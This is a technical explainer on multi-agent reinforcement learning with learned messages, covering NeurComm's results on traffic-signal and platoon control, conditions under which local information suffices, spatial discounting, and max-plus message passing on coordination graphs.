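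where the advantage $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ is the return that followed minus the critic's estimate. If an action turned out better than the critic expected, lowering the loss makes that action more likely. The second term, with its small weight $\beta$, keeps the probabilities spread out so that the agents continue to explore. The return counts the rewards of the whole team, in some runs with a discount for distant agents.

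Since $h_{i,t}$ depends on the neighbours' messages, gradients flow back from the receiver to the sender, as in DIAL, but here they also flow back through time. The gradient of light 4's loss at step 12 reaches light 3's memory from step 11, light 2's memory from step 10, and the weights that produced them. Chu and colleagues prove that every agent's encoders and LSTM receive gradients from every other agent's losses, except, for agents $d$ links apart, those in the first $d-1$ steps of a batch. Traffic batches have 120 steps, so even for opposite corners of the grid, only the losses from the first seven steps are excluded. The output layer that produces an agent's action probabilities trains only on that agent's own loss.

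According to the proposition that sums this up, each agent "learns the message to optimize the control performance of all other agents". The proof shows only that a path for the gradient exists. The gradient may be tiny by the time it arrives. If each of eight hops halved it, about 0.4% would be left. Even following a strong gradient doesn't guarantee that the agents reach an optimum. Chu and colleagues do not prove that the memories approach a fixed point, that training reaches an equilibrium, or that the joint policy is optimal.

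### Results on the road

Chu and colleagues tested NeurComm on the five-by-five grid, on a map of 28 junctions in Monaco, and on a platoon of eight cars. The Monaco junctions have two to six signal settings each, which makes them harder to coordinate. The cars should keep 20 metres apart at a set speed. Each car picks one of four settings for a simple built-in speed controller every tenth of a second. In the catch-up task, the first car starts with a gap of 60 to 80 metres ahead of it. In the slow-down task, the platoon must brake to 15 metres per second from a much higher speed. Each car receives a penalty of 1,000 for a collision.

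Chu and colleagues tested five competing methods. In CommNet and DIAL, agents send messages without fingerprints. In FPrint, an agent uses only its own state and its neighbours' fingerprints. In IA2C and ConseNet, agents act without messages, though ConseNet averages parts of the neighbours' critics during training. They trained every method for a million steps, then froze the weights and ran 50 test episodes. Returns closer to zero are better.

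| Method | Grid | Monaco | Catch-up | Slow-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurComm | **−136.1** | **−226.3** | −94.6 | −934.7 |
| CommNet | −165.1 | −263.0 | −95.6 | −950.8 |
| DIAL | −214.4 | −339.4 | −246.4 | −1112 |
| FPrint | −155.9 | −359.4 | **−57.8** | **−697.9** |
| IA2C | −160.2 | −369.7 | −261.7 | −2209 |
| ConseNet | −187.5 | −528.9 | −419.7 | −1038 |

NeurComm came first on both traffic maps, 13% ahead of FPrint on the grid and 14% ahead of CommNet in Monaco. On the grid, the average delay per trip was 293 seconds with NeurComm and 2,067 seconds with IA2C.

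In Monaco, NeurComm's agents coordinated well on their goal and earned the best return, but they made journeys worse, a result few cities would want. The average trip delay was 569 seconds, nearly twice the 295 seconds under IA2C, and cars moved at 0.55 metres per second instead of 2.36. Chu and colleagues explain that the communicating agents held cars back on short roads where traffic enters the map. A short road has room for only a short queue, so holding cars there lowers a queue-based reward only slightly.

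FPrint did better than NeurComm in both platoon tasks. Chu and colleagues suggest that delayed information may not help when cars must react quickly. But NeurComm agents receive everything that FPrint agents do, and would act the same way if the weights on their extra inputs were zero. NeurComm could therefore have represented a better policy than the one it learned. Chance could also explain the gap in the slow-down task. NeurComm crashed in 13 of 50 test runs and FPrint in 8, a difference that could easily arise by luck, and each crash carries a very large penalty. Chu and colleagues also don't report how much these returns vary between training runs.

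An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, compared four versions: one that sums its inputs and sends no fingerprints, one that concatenates the inputs instead, one that sums them but sends fingerprints, and one that makes both changes. All four learned about equally well in the catch-up task. In the harder tasks, each change improved the learning curve in some cases, and the improvements added up when the two were combined.

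Even with the best platoon controllers, the first car reached a steady speed and gap while the last one kept fluctuating. Chu and colleagues blame the built-in speed controller and communication delay. Du, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Model-based Policy Optimization for Decentralized Networked Systems*, later used the same speed controller, and in the catch-up task their first, fifth and eighth cars all settled at a gap of 20 metres and a speed of 15 metres per second. So the speed controller alone can't explain the fluctuations. Du and colleagues' agents exchange plain states, without learned memories, and train on a learned model of how their neighbourhood will develop. They were not compared with NeurComm, but they learned faster than IC3Net's agents, which do send LSTM memories.

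In a larger test, reported in *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Lu and Xuan (2025) ran NeurComm five times on each of the two original maps and three maps of Manhattan with 33, 51 and 167 junctions. Their own method, BayesG, uses the same three kinds of information, but each agent learns which neighbours to ignore at a given moment. BayesG earned more reward than NeurComm on all five maps. Basing the choice of neighbours on memories worked better than basing it on states, and using all three kinds of information worked best. On the grid, NeurComm still relieved some bottlenecks that remained under CommNet and IA2C, which agrees with the original ranking.

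Wiggins, Meng and colleagues (2023) found in *Characterizing Speed Performance of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that communication took up 72% of the time NeurComm needed to gather experience and 47% of the time it needed to update the weights. Doubling the number of agents doubled the time needed for each. This matters mainly for training, where one processor thread simulated all the agents in turn, because on a real road each junction could have its own computer.

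### Does the memory settle?

In traffic, the memories keep changing because new cars keep arriving, so checking whether they would settle means keeping the situation constant while the exchange runs. Weil, Bao and colleagues (2024) did this with a related scheme in *Towards Generalizability of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Graphs with Recurrent Message Passing*. Each of 20 routers in a data network has an LSTM memory, which it updates once per time step using the sum of its neighbours' memories. All routers use the same weights at every step, so the exchange can continue for any length of time. In one test, each router estimated its distance to every other router while the true distances stayed fixed. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimates.

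| Steps of message passing | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 8 steps | 4.98 | 2.91 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 3.75 |
| Trained on 16 steps | 5.02 | 2.98 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The error falls for the first eight steps, as information from more distant routers arrives. After that, the error of the network trained on eight steps rises, and by step 32 it is higher than it was at step 2. Training on 16 steps greatly slows this rise. The training error covered only the steps in the training sequence, so the routers were not trained to keep a good answer after those steps.

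Weil and colleagues then trained the memories together with agents that steer data packets through the network. In one example where they tracked the memories, these soon nearly settled, changing little from step to step. They changed more again when a link became slower at step 50. After that, one of three trained models moved more packets than a method that recalculated the shortest paths at every step.

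In about 12% of test runs with one trained model, however, some packets went round in loops and never arrived. Weil and colleagues fixed this with a rule that forbids packets to revisit a router and drops any packet that has nowhere left to go. On links with limited capacity, the rule raised deliveries per step from 2.10 to 2.38, compared with 2.26 when packets always take the shortest path.

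## What must be true of the environment for local messages to be enough?

In NeurComm, information about a queue $d$ hops away arrives $d-1$ time steps late. This does little harm if the cars need $d$ steps to arrive, because the agent learns about them one step ahead. If their effect arrives sooner, the agent has to act without warning. Messages between neighbours can therefore be enough in one environment but not in another, even when the agents use the same network.

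### The spatiotemporal Markov property

A process has the Markov property if its present state contains everything about its past that helps to predict its future. Chu and colleagues extend this idea from time to space. They assume that an agent's next local state depends only on the current states and actions of the agent and its neighbours:

$$p_i(s_{i,t+1} \mid s_{\mathcal{V}_i,t}, a_{i,t}) = \sum_{a_{\mathcal{N}_i,t}} \Big[\prod_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \pi_j(a_{j,t} \mid \tilde{s}_{j,t})\Big]\; p(s_{i,t+1} \mid s_{\mathcal{V}_i,t}, a_{i,t}, a_{\mathcal{N}_i,t}).$$

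Here $\mathcal{V}_i$ is agent $i$ and its neighbours, and $\tilde{s}_j$ is everything agent $j$ knows after receiving its messages. The last factor describes how the traffic moves. The product gives the probability that the neighbours choose a particular combination of actions, and the sum averages over all combinations. Given the states and actions in the neighbourhood, information about any other agent would not improve the prediction.

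Traffic has this property only if the time steps are short enough. Suppose the blocks are 200 metres long and cars drive at 20 metres per second, the speed limit on the main streets of Chu and colleagues' grid. In a five-second step, a car covers half a block, so cars carry the effect of a light at most one junction per step. If the lights changed only once a minute, a car that met only green lights could drive 1,200 metres, or six blocks, in one step. The five-by-five grid is only four blocks across, so the next queue at a junction would depend on lights at the far side of the map, and the property would fail.

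A designer can fix this by adding edges to the graph, but with one-minute steps almost every light would become a neighbour of every other. Shortening the steps also works, but if they are too short the lights can switch too often, which is partly why Chu and colleagues chose five seconds.

Short time steps also make hidden state a problem. If the detectors reach back 50 metres from the junction, a car that leaves one junction drives 150 metres before the next detectors register it. For 7.5 seconds, or one to two time steps, the car is missing from every agent's readings. Predicting the next readings then requires earlier readings as well as the present ones. Chu and colleagues exclude this problem from their definitions by assuming that agents observe the true state. In practice, their agents have LSTM memories, which can at least partly compensate for the missing information.

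Rain causes a subtler failure, because it slows cars everywhere at once without any junction affecting another. If no agent observes the rain, slow traffic at a junction across the city is evidence of rain, and so helps to predict the queue at this one. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues, 2026) allows for this with a shared state that changes by its own rules and enters every agent's transition. Given the shared state and the neighbourhood, the other agents again add nothing to the prediction. Neighbours' messages can therefore be enough if every light has a rain sensor.

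This repair works for weather, or for a broadcast announcing a public holiday, because the agents cannot influence either. It doesn't work for a navigation app that collects queue lengths across the city and reroutes drivers, because the app lets a jam at any junction affect any other in a single step.

Strictly speaking, Chu and colleagues' platoon of eight cars lacks the property, although they consider it an example. A collision between any two cars ends the run for all of them, so a crash at the front immediately changes the state of the last car, seven cars back.

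### Local rewards and fading influence

The spatiotemporal Markov property concerns only how states change. Many results also assume that rewards are local, meaning each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action and, at most, those of its neighbours. A reward based on the queue at one junction is local. Suppose instead that the team gets a bonus whenever all 25 queues are shorter than ten cars. Cars still move from junction to junction as before, but no agent can tell from its neighbourhood whether the team has earned the bonus. The platoon's collision penalty has the same problem, because every car receives it. The variational method that Chao Qu and others proposed as an alternative to NeurComm also relies on local rewards.

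*Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Induced Local Value Functions* (2022) uses separate graphs for whose state affects whose, who observes whom, and whose reward depends on whose state and action. The links over which agents send messages are distinct from all three. For example, adding a radio link between two agents lets them exchange messages, but it doesn't add a road that carries traffic between them.

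Distant agents can matter a lot even when transitions and rewards are both local. Suppose ten agents stand in a line, and each agent's next state is the current state of the agent on its left. Only the last agent earns a reward, which is 1 whenever its state is 1. The first agent's current state then determines the last agent's reward nine steps later. That reward counts for 91% of an immediate one if the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, but only 0.2% if $\gamma$ is 0.5. Whether an agent can ignore distant agents therefore depends on both how many hops their influence travels per step and how quickly it fades.

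### Discounting distant rewards

Chu and colleagues build such fading into the training goal. Each agent learns to increase the return

$$R_{i,t} = \sum_{\tau=t}^{T} \gamma^{\tau-t} \sum_{j} \alpha^{d_{ij}}\, r_{j,\tau},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of hops between agents $i$ and $j$, and $\alpha$ is the spatial discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$ every agent's reward counts equally, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 only the agent's own reward counts. On the five-by-five grid, the reward at the opposite corner has a weight of 43% if $\alpha = 0.9$ and 17% if $\alpha = 0.8$. The factor comes from NeurComm's predecessor, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, which used it to scale down both the rewards and the observations of neighbouring agents, so that each light would concentrate on nearby traffic.

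Agents could serve the team better by giving less weight to the team's reward. If an agent's return includes the queues at 24 other junctions, most of the variation in that return has nothing to do with what the agent did. An agent that observes only its neighbourhood can't explain this variation, which obscures the effect of its own actions.

Discounting effects by distance changes the goal. Suppose a traffic light can shorten its own queue by 10 cars, but doing so adds 4 cars at each of three junctions three hops away. This increases the total by 2 cars, so the team is worse off. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the 12 extra cars count as about 8.7 ($12\alpha^3$), so the light's objective still favors the change. With $\alpha = 0.95$, they count as about 10.3, which is enough to rule it out.

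Chu and colleagues tried five values from 0.6 to 1 for each method and task, and kept the best:

| Method | Grid | Monaco | Catch-up | Slow-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurComm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CommNet | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DIAL | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FPrint | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| IA2C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| ConseNet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Agents that send learned messages could usually train on the whole team's reward, while agents without them did better with some discounting. This fits the explanation above, since messages carry information about the distant queues that the return includes. The catch-up column is weak evidence, because IA2C and CommNet learned about equally well in it with discount factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 1. No method did best with a factor of 0.6. According to Chu and colleagues, the discounted problem has to stay close to the real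 one.

A lower value mainly indicates that a method has trouble learning from distant rewards. The values don't measure how far influence reaches in the environment, since the best value was 1.0 for NeurComm and 0.9 for the other five methods on the same Monaco streets.

The factor also ignores timing. It gives a distant queue the same weight now as in a minute's time, relative to a nearby queue at the same moment, even though the agent's current action can't affect the distant queue yet. Rashwan and colleagues propose a value function that takes this into account:

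$$V_D(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Gamma^{t+1} R_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad \Gamma = \gamma A D^{-1}.$$

Here $R_t$ lists all the agents' rewards, $A$ records which agents influence which (including themselves), and $D$ counts how many agents influence each one. Multiplying by $\Gamma$ splits each reward equally among the agents that can influence it and discounts it once. In a line of five lights, a reward of −6 at light 3 gives lights 2, 3 and 4 a share of −2 each, before discounting. If the reward comes one step later, the formula splits it twice, and lights 1 and 5 also get a share. The formula therefore passes credit back through the graph at the same speed that influence spreads.

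No reward gets lost in the splitting, so the average of the agents' values is exactly the team's value. In tests on firefighting, graph colouring and the control of radio transmitters, Rashwan and colleagues obtained up to 11% more reward than with critics that estimate either the whole team's value or an undiluted local one. But each agent still gives distant rewards less weight than the team does, which the researchers warn can hurt in tasks that require coordination over long distances.

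### How quickly does distant influence fade?

An agent can leave distant agents out of its calculations without changing its goal if they barely affect its value anyway. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, made this precise. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the expected return from agent $i$'s own rewards if the team starts in situation $s$ with joint action $a$ and then follows its policies. Let $\mathcal{N}_i^\kappa$ be the agents within $\kappa$ hops of agent $i$, including itself, and $\mathcal{N}_{-i}^\kappa$ all the others. The exponential decay property holds if there are numbers $c$ and $\rho < 1$ such that

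$$\big|Q_i(s_{\mathcal{N}_i^\kappa}, s_{\mathcal{N}_{-i}^\kappa}, a_{\mathcal{N}_i^\kappa}, a_{\mathcal{N}_{-i}^\kappa}) - Q_i(s_{\mathcal{N}_i^\kappa}, s'_{\mathcal{N}_{-i}^\kappa}, a_{\mathcal{N}_i^\kappa}, a'_{\mathcal{N}_{-i}^\kappa})\big| \le c\,\rho^{\kappa+1}$$

for all states and actions. In words, if everything within $\kappa$ hops stays the same and everything beyond changes in any way at all, agent $i$'s value changes by at most $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$.

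Discounting alone guarantees this if transitions and rewards are local and each agent acts on its own state. A change $\kappa+1$ hops away then needs at least $\kappa+1$ steps to reach agent $i$, so the rewards before that stay the same. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, each later reward can change by at most $\bar r$, and the total change is at most

$$\sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \bar r = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

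So $\rho = \gamma$, and $c = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the largest possible return. The table gives the bound as a percentage of that maximum.

| Hops included ($\kappa$) | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| 3 | 6% | 66% | 96% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 39% | 91% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 11% | 81% |

Chu and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0.99$, and no two lights on their grid are more than eight hops apart, so this guarantee is practically useless in their case. The true influence may be far smaller than the bound, but we can't establish that from discounting.

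The guarantee is stronger if the effects of past states and actions fade quickly. Qu, Wierman and Li show that if the probabilities of an agent's state and action approach their long-run values at a rate of $\mu^t$, then $\rho$ falls to $\gamma\mu$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\mu = 0.5$ and a constant of 1 in the mixing condition, including three hops leaves an error of at most 0.24% of the maximum return, instead of 96%. These effects fade much more slowly in rush-hour traffic. If a jam takes ten minutes to shrink by half and each step is five seconds, $\mu$ is about 0.994, which barely lowers $\rho$.

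Because of the decay property, each agent can replace $Q_i$ with a truncated version that depends only on the states and actions within $\kappa$ hops. The truncated version is a weighted average of $Q_i$ over everything farther away. If $Q_i$ varies between 7.0 and 7.2 depending on distant traffic while the nearby situation stays fixed, any weighted average lies within 0.2 of the true value. As $\kappa$ grows, the error in the policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, shrinks at the same rate as the truncation error.

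Truncation can make the table much smaller. Suppose each light distinguishes ten queue lengths and has five settings, giving 50 combinations. A table for all 25 lights would need about $3 \times 10^{42}$ entries, while a table for a light and its four neighbours needs about 312 million. With two hops, the neighbourhood grows to 13 lights and the table to about $10^{22}$ entries. Increasing $\kappa$ reduces the error exponentially, but the table grows exponentially with the number of agents in the neighbourhood. On a dense graph, where a few hops reach almost every agent, truncation barely reduces the table's size, as Qu, Wierman and Li acknowledge.

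The agents need this information only during training, to estimate values. After training, each agent acts on its own state and sends no messages.

### Agents that react spread influence faster

Agents that communicate act on more than their own state, which weakens the argument from discounting. Suppose a queue builds up at light 1. Light 2 receives a message about it and turns green in the same time step, and the cars it releases change the queue at light 3. Light 1 has affected light 3 in one step, although they are two hops apart and the cars moved only one hop. Chu and colleagues' equation doesn't show this, because its left side lists only the states in agent $i$'s neighbourhood, while the neighbours' policies on the right side depend on messages from farther away.

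An agent four hops away can notice the effect of such a chain of reactions after two steps, before it learns the cause, because NeurComm takes three steps to deliver the original reading.

*Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this. If policies respond to states up to $\kappa_\pi$ hops away, influence can cross $\kappa_\pi + 1$ hops per step, and the guaranteed decay rate slows from $\gamma$ to $\gamma^{1/(\kappa_\pi+1)}$. For agents that respond to their neighbours, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a rate of about 0.95 per hop. At 20 hops, the error bound in the table above would rise from 11% to roughly a third. Extra rounds of messages within a time step have the same drawback, because letting agents respond to more distant events also makes their values depend on each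 other over longer distances.

These limits restrict speed but not how strongly the agents react. That strength matters most when the team maximises its long-run average reward, because there is then no $\gamma$ to dampen the effects. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) showed that exponential decay still holds if the interactions between agents are weak enough. Its test for weakness uses the most disruptive actions possible, even if the agents never take them.

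Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, replaced this worst-case test by one that depends on the policy. They measure influence by how far a change in one agent can shift another's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $C^\pi_{j \leftarrow i}$ be the influence of agent $i$'s current state on agent $j$'s next state under the joint policy $\pi$. They prove that

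$$C^\pi_{j \leftarrow i} \;\le\; E^{\mathrm{s}}_{j \leftarrow i} + \sum_k E^{\mathrm{a}}_{j \leftarrow k}\, \Pi_{k \leftarrow i}(\pi).$$

The term $E^{\mathrm{s}}$ is the direct effect of one agent's state on another agent's next state, with all actions held fixed. The sum covers the indirect effect, in which agent $i$'s state changes agent $k$'s action ($\Pi$), which then changes agent $j$'s next state ($E^{\mathrm{a}}$).

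In their simplest example, agent 2's next state copies agent 1's action. The worst-case test gives an influence of 1, the maximum. But if agent 1 chooses the first of two actions with probability 0.55 in one state and 0.45 in the other, its state shifts agent 2's probabilities by only 0.1. In traffic, an upstream light completely controls how many cars arrive, but if it runs on a nearly fixed schedule, its own queue has little effect downstream.

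The right-hand sides for all pairs of agents form a matrix, $H^\pi = E^{\mathrm{s}} + E^{\mathrm{a}}\Pi(\pi)$. If its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1, influence dies out exponentially along chains of agents. The older test required every row of the influence matrix to sum to less than 1. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example

$$H^\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

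in which agent 1 influences agent 2 but not the reverse. The second row sums to 1.2, so the old test fails. Both eigenvalues are 0.6, so the new one succeeds.

Agents can work out for themselves how much they matter, by exchanging messages. Let $b_i$ be the largest change that agent $i$'s state can make to the immediate reward. Each agent starts with $x_i^{(0)} = b_i$, and in each round it computes

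$$x_i^{(k+1)} = b_i + \sum_j H^\pi_{j \leftarrow i}\, x_j^{(k)}$$

from the numbers of the agents it influences. If the spectral radius is below 1, these messages provably settle, at an upper limit on how much each agent's state can affect the team's long-run value. In the example, with $b = (1, 1)$, they approach 6.25 for agent 1 and 2.5 for agent 2. Chakraborty and colleagues put the error after ten rounds below 0.01, but this leaves out a constant factor. Adding up the terms gives an error of 0.12 for agent 1, and it takes sixteen rounds to get below 0.01. Unlike the messages in NeurComm, these follow a fixed formula, and the agents end up with a certificate of locality rather than an action.

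With discounting, the condition becomes $\gamma\rho(H^\pi) < 1$, where $\rho(H^\pi)$ is the spectral radius of $H^\pi$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a spectral radius of 0.5, Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 7 hops, compared with about 458 with discounting alone.

The designer can affect $\Pi$ through the temperature $\tau$, which controls how random a policy is. If a policy's action probabilities are proportional to $\exp(g/\tau)$, and a change in agent $i$'s state changes agent $k$'s scores $g$ by at most $L$, then $\Pi_{k \leftarrow i} \le L/(2\tau)$. With $L = 1$, a temperature of 2 caps the reaction at 0.25, while a temperature of 0.5 gives a cap of 1, which is no restriction. A higher temperature makes influence fade faster, but the agents then choose good actions less reliably. The convention "whoever stands further north goes left" works only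 if agents react sharply to each other's positions, which a high temperature prevents. A rule such as "agent 1 always goes left" avoids this conflict because agent 1's action is certain and doesn't depend on anything else.

The framework assumes a finite number of states and actions, and agents that draw their actions independently. It doesn't need a graph in advance, because the non-zero entries of $H^\pi$ define one. However, it requires $E^{\mathrm{s}}$ and $E^{\mathrm{a}}$, which are worst cases over all situations, and nobody knows them for a real city. The paper also describes a way to improve the policies one agent at a time, but although the certificate is local, this improvement in general still requires information about the whole team's rewards.

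### Can local policies match the best global one?

Fading influence under a given policy doesn't show that agents with local information can do nearly as well as agents that know everything. For example, traffic lights on fixed timers don't react to anything, which removes from $H^\pi$ all influence that passes through the agents' behaviour, but they may still control traffic badly.

*Local Policies for Graph-Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) assumes that each agent's next state depends only on states and actions within one hop. It also limits how influence spreads, using a stability matrix similar in purpose to the influence matrices above. Under these conditions, it proves that policies using only the states within $m$ hops can approximate the best global policy, with a loss that shrinks exponentially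 in $m$. If the loss halved with every hop, for instance, ten hops would reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. In the earlier *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the loss shrank only polynomially.

Exponential improvement also seems to be about the best one can hope for. *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025) studies agents that affect each other only when they are close. It constructs three policies whose loss shrinks exponentially as the agents can see farther, and proves a lower bound that matches this rate up to constant factors. If the task ends at a known time, the distance agents need to see changes as the task proceeds. *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (2026) works out the smallest radius they need at each time step and uses this to justify GNN policies. The reasoning is again about speed, because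 a distant event can't matter if too few steps remain for its effects to arrive.

The theorem by Faizal and colleagues is encouraging for learned messages, but it assumes that agents know the current states within $m$ hops. To provide these, a network needs $m$ rounds of messages per time step, and the messages must preserve the relevant details. NeurComm has only one exchange per step, so agents receive current states only from direct neighbours. Each agent in the theorem also has its own policy, so the result doesn't guarantee that a GNN with shared weights can represent the solution.

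Even if a good set of local policies exists, the agents still have to find it, and if several sets are equally good, they have to settle on the same one. The two agents who must go through different doors face that choice even with complete information.

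## What happens when agents negotiate a joint action by max-plus?

Two agents who must go through different doors need to compare pairs of choices, because neither door is good or bad in itself. A coordination graph lets them do this. Each edge carries a payoff for every pair of actions that its two agents might take, and the team's value is the sum of these payoffs and of any preferences that individual agents have:

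$$q(a) = \sum_i f_i(a_i) + \sum_{\{i,j\}} f_{ij}(a_i, a_j).$$

In max-plus, agents exchange messages to search for the joint action with the highest total payoff. Many researchers call it max-sum, or min-sum when the agents minimise costs. The messages follow a fixed formula, so we can say much more about where they settle than we can for CommNet or NeurComm.

### One number for each action of the receiver

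Agent $i$'s message to agent $j$ contains one number for each action that $j$ might take:

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = \max_{a_i}\Big[f_i(a_i) + f_{ij}(a_i, a_j) + \sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_i,\, k \neq j} \mu_{ki}(a_i)\Big].$$

This number is the best payoff that $i$'s side of the graph can achieve if $j$ takes action $a_j$. The sum leaves out $j$'s message to $i$, because otherwise $j$ would get its own information back as if it were new. After the last round, each agent adds its own preferences to the messages it has received and takes the action with the highest sum.

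For example, three traffic lights stand in a row, and each can give green to eastbound (E) or northbound (N) traffic. Lights 1 and 2 earn 4 if both choose E and 3 if both choose N. Lights 2 and 3 earn 1 if both choose E and 3 if both choose N. Neighbours that choose differently earn 0. The table gives each message as two numbers, the first for E and the second for N.

| Message | Round 1 | Round 2 |
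|---|---|---|
| Light 1 to light 2 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Light 3 to light 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Light 2 to light 1 | 4, 3 | 5, 6 |
| Light 2 to light 3 | 1, 3 | 5, 6 |

After one round, light 1 has information only about its own edge and chooses E, while the other two choose N, for a total of 3. In the second round, light 2's message to light 1 includes what light 3 sent. The message gives N a value of 6, because light 2 can also choose N and earn 3 on each edge. It gives E a value of at most 4 + 1 = 5. All three lights now choose N and earn 6, the highest possible total.

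A third round would change nothing. Each light now has a sum of 5 for E and 6 for N, and these are the best totals the team can reach with that light on E or on N.

The same calculation takes little compute on the five-by-five grid with five settings per light. The grid has 40 edges, so the agents send 80 messages of five numbers each per round, and computing each number requires comparing five options. They therefore evaluate 2,000 options per round, compared with about $3 \times 10^{17}$ joint actions.

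Max-plus can fail when the best joint actions tie. Suppose the two agents at the doors earn 1 for choosing different doors. Each sends the other a 1 for left and a 1 for right, since it can always take the remaining door. The messages settle immediately, but both agents are indifferent and may pick the same door. An extra 0.01 for agent 1 going left is enough to break the tie. Its message becomes 1 for left and 1.01 for right, so agent 2 goes right and agent 1 goes left.

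### Learned payoffs with a fixed message rule

In robotics, designers often specify the payoffs themselves. The deep coordination graph (DCG) by Böhmer and colleagues instead learns them with neural networks and keeps the max-plus formula. A recurrent network with 64 units compresses each agent's past observations and actions into a vector $h_i$. One network turns this vector into the agent's own preferences, and another turns the vectors of two neighbours into a table of payoffs:

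$$q(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f^{v}(a_i \mid h_i) + \frac{1}{2|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{\{i,j\}}\Big[f^{e}(a_i, a_j \mid h_i, h_j) + f^{e}(a_j, a_i \mid h_j, h_i)\Big],$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of edges. Averaging over both orders makes it irrelevant which agent comes first. All agents and edges share the same networks, but each agent's input includes its ID, so agents with identical observations can still act differently.

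The payoff tables can get large. In some of the StarCraft battles that Böhmer and colleagues used as tests, each agent had 13 actions, so each edge's table had 169 entries, and a training step corrects only the entries for action pairs that the agents chose. The researchers therefore also tried computing each entry as a sum of $K$ products, $\sum_k \hat{f}_k(a_i)\,\bar{f}_k(a_j)$. With $K = 1$, the network has to produce only 26 numbers per table.

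DCG trains with the same kind of loss as DGN, but for joint actions, and uses max-plus to find the best next joint action. The value of the joint action taken is a sum of payoffs, so the loss can train the payoffs directly, without sending gradients back through the rounds of messages. In DIAL and CommNet, the sender has to learn what to send from gradients of the receiver's error. A GNN could in principle learn the maximisation too, but Böhmer and colleagues expect that this would need additional training losses and might not be feasible in practice.

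Every round uses the same formula, so one can run another round to check whether the messages have settled. But max-plus only maximises the payoffs it receives. If the network has learned payoffs that wrongly favour two traffic lights both turning green eastward, even perfect message passing will select that joint action.

The shape of the graph also matters. In Böhmer and colleagues' predator-and-prey experiments, the most reliable version connected every pair of agents, which creates many cycles in the graph.

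### A triangle that never settles

In a tree, which is a graph without cycles, exactly one path connects any two agents, so each agent's payoffs reach every other agent once. The messages stop changing after about as many rounds as the longest path has edges. If there are no ties, the resulting joint action is optimal.

In a cycle, the information an agent sends comes back to it. *Beyond Trees* (Zivan, Lev and Galiki, 2020) summarises earlier proofs that, on graphs with a single cycle, max-plus either converges to the optimal joint action or oscillates periodically.

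Three agents in a triangle show how the oscillation arises. Each goes left or right, and the team gets a penalty of 1 for every pair that makes the same choice. Agent 1 slightly prefers left, so it gets an extra penalty of 0.1 for going right. With three agents and two directions, at least one pair must match, so the lowest possible penalty is 1.

The agents are now minimising, and only differences between actions affect their choices. We can therefore reduce each message to a single number, the extra cost to the receiver of going right instead of left. If right is 0.1 more expensive for the sender, the sender leans left, which makes left 0.1 more expensive for the receiver. Each agent thus adds up its own preference and the message from the third agent, and passes on the result with the opposite sign. (Results beyond 1 or −1 would be cut off there, because a matching pair never costs more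 than 1.)

Agents 2 and 3 are in the same position, so their messages are equal. In the table, agents break ties by going left.

| Round | Agent 1 to 2 and 3 | Between 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 to agent 1 | Agent 1 goes | Agents 2 and 3 go | Team cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | Left | Right | 1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Left | Left (tie) | 3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Right | Left (tie) | 1.1 |
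| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Right | Left | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | Right | Left (tie) | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left | Left (tie) | 3 |

After round 6 all the messages are back at their starting value of zero, so the same six rounds repeat forever. Agent 1's preference for left passes around the triangle, changes sign three times, and returns to it as evidence for going right. After another lap it cancels out. The agents happen to find an optimal joint action in round 1, but whether they take it depends on when the designer stops the exchange.

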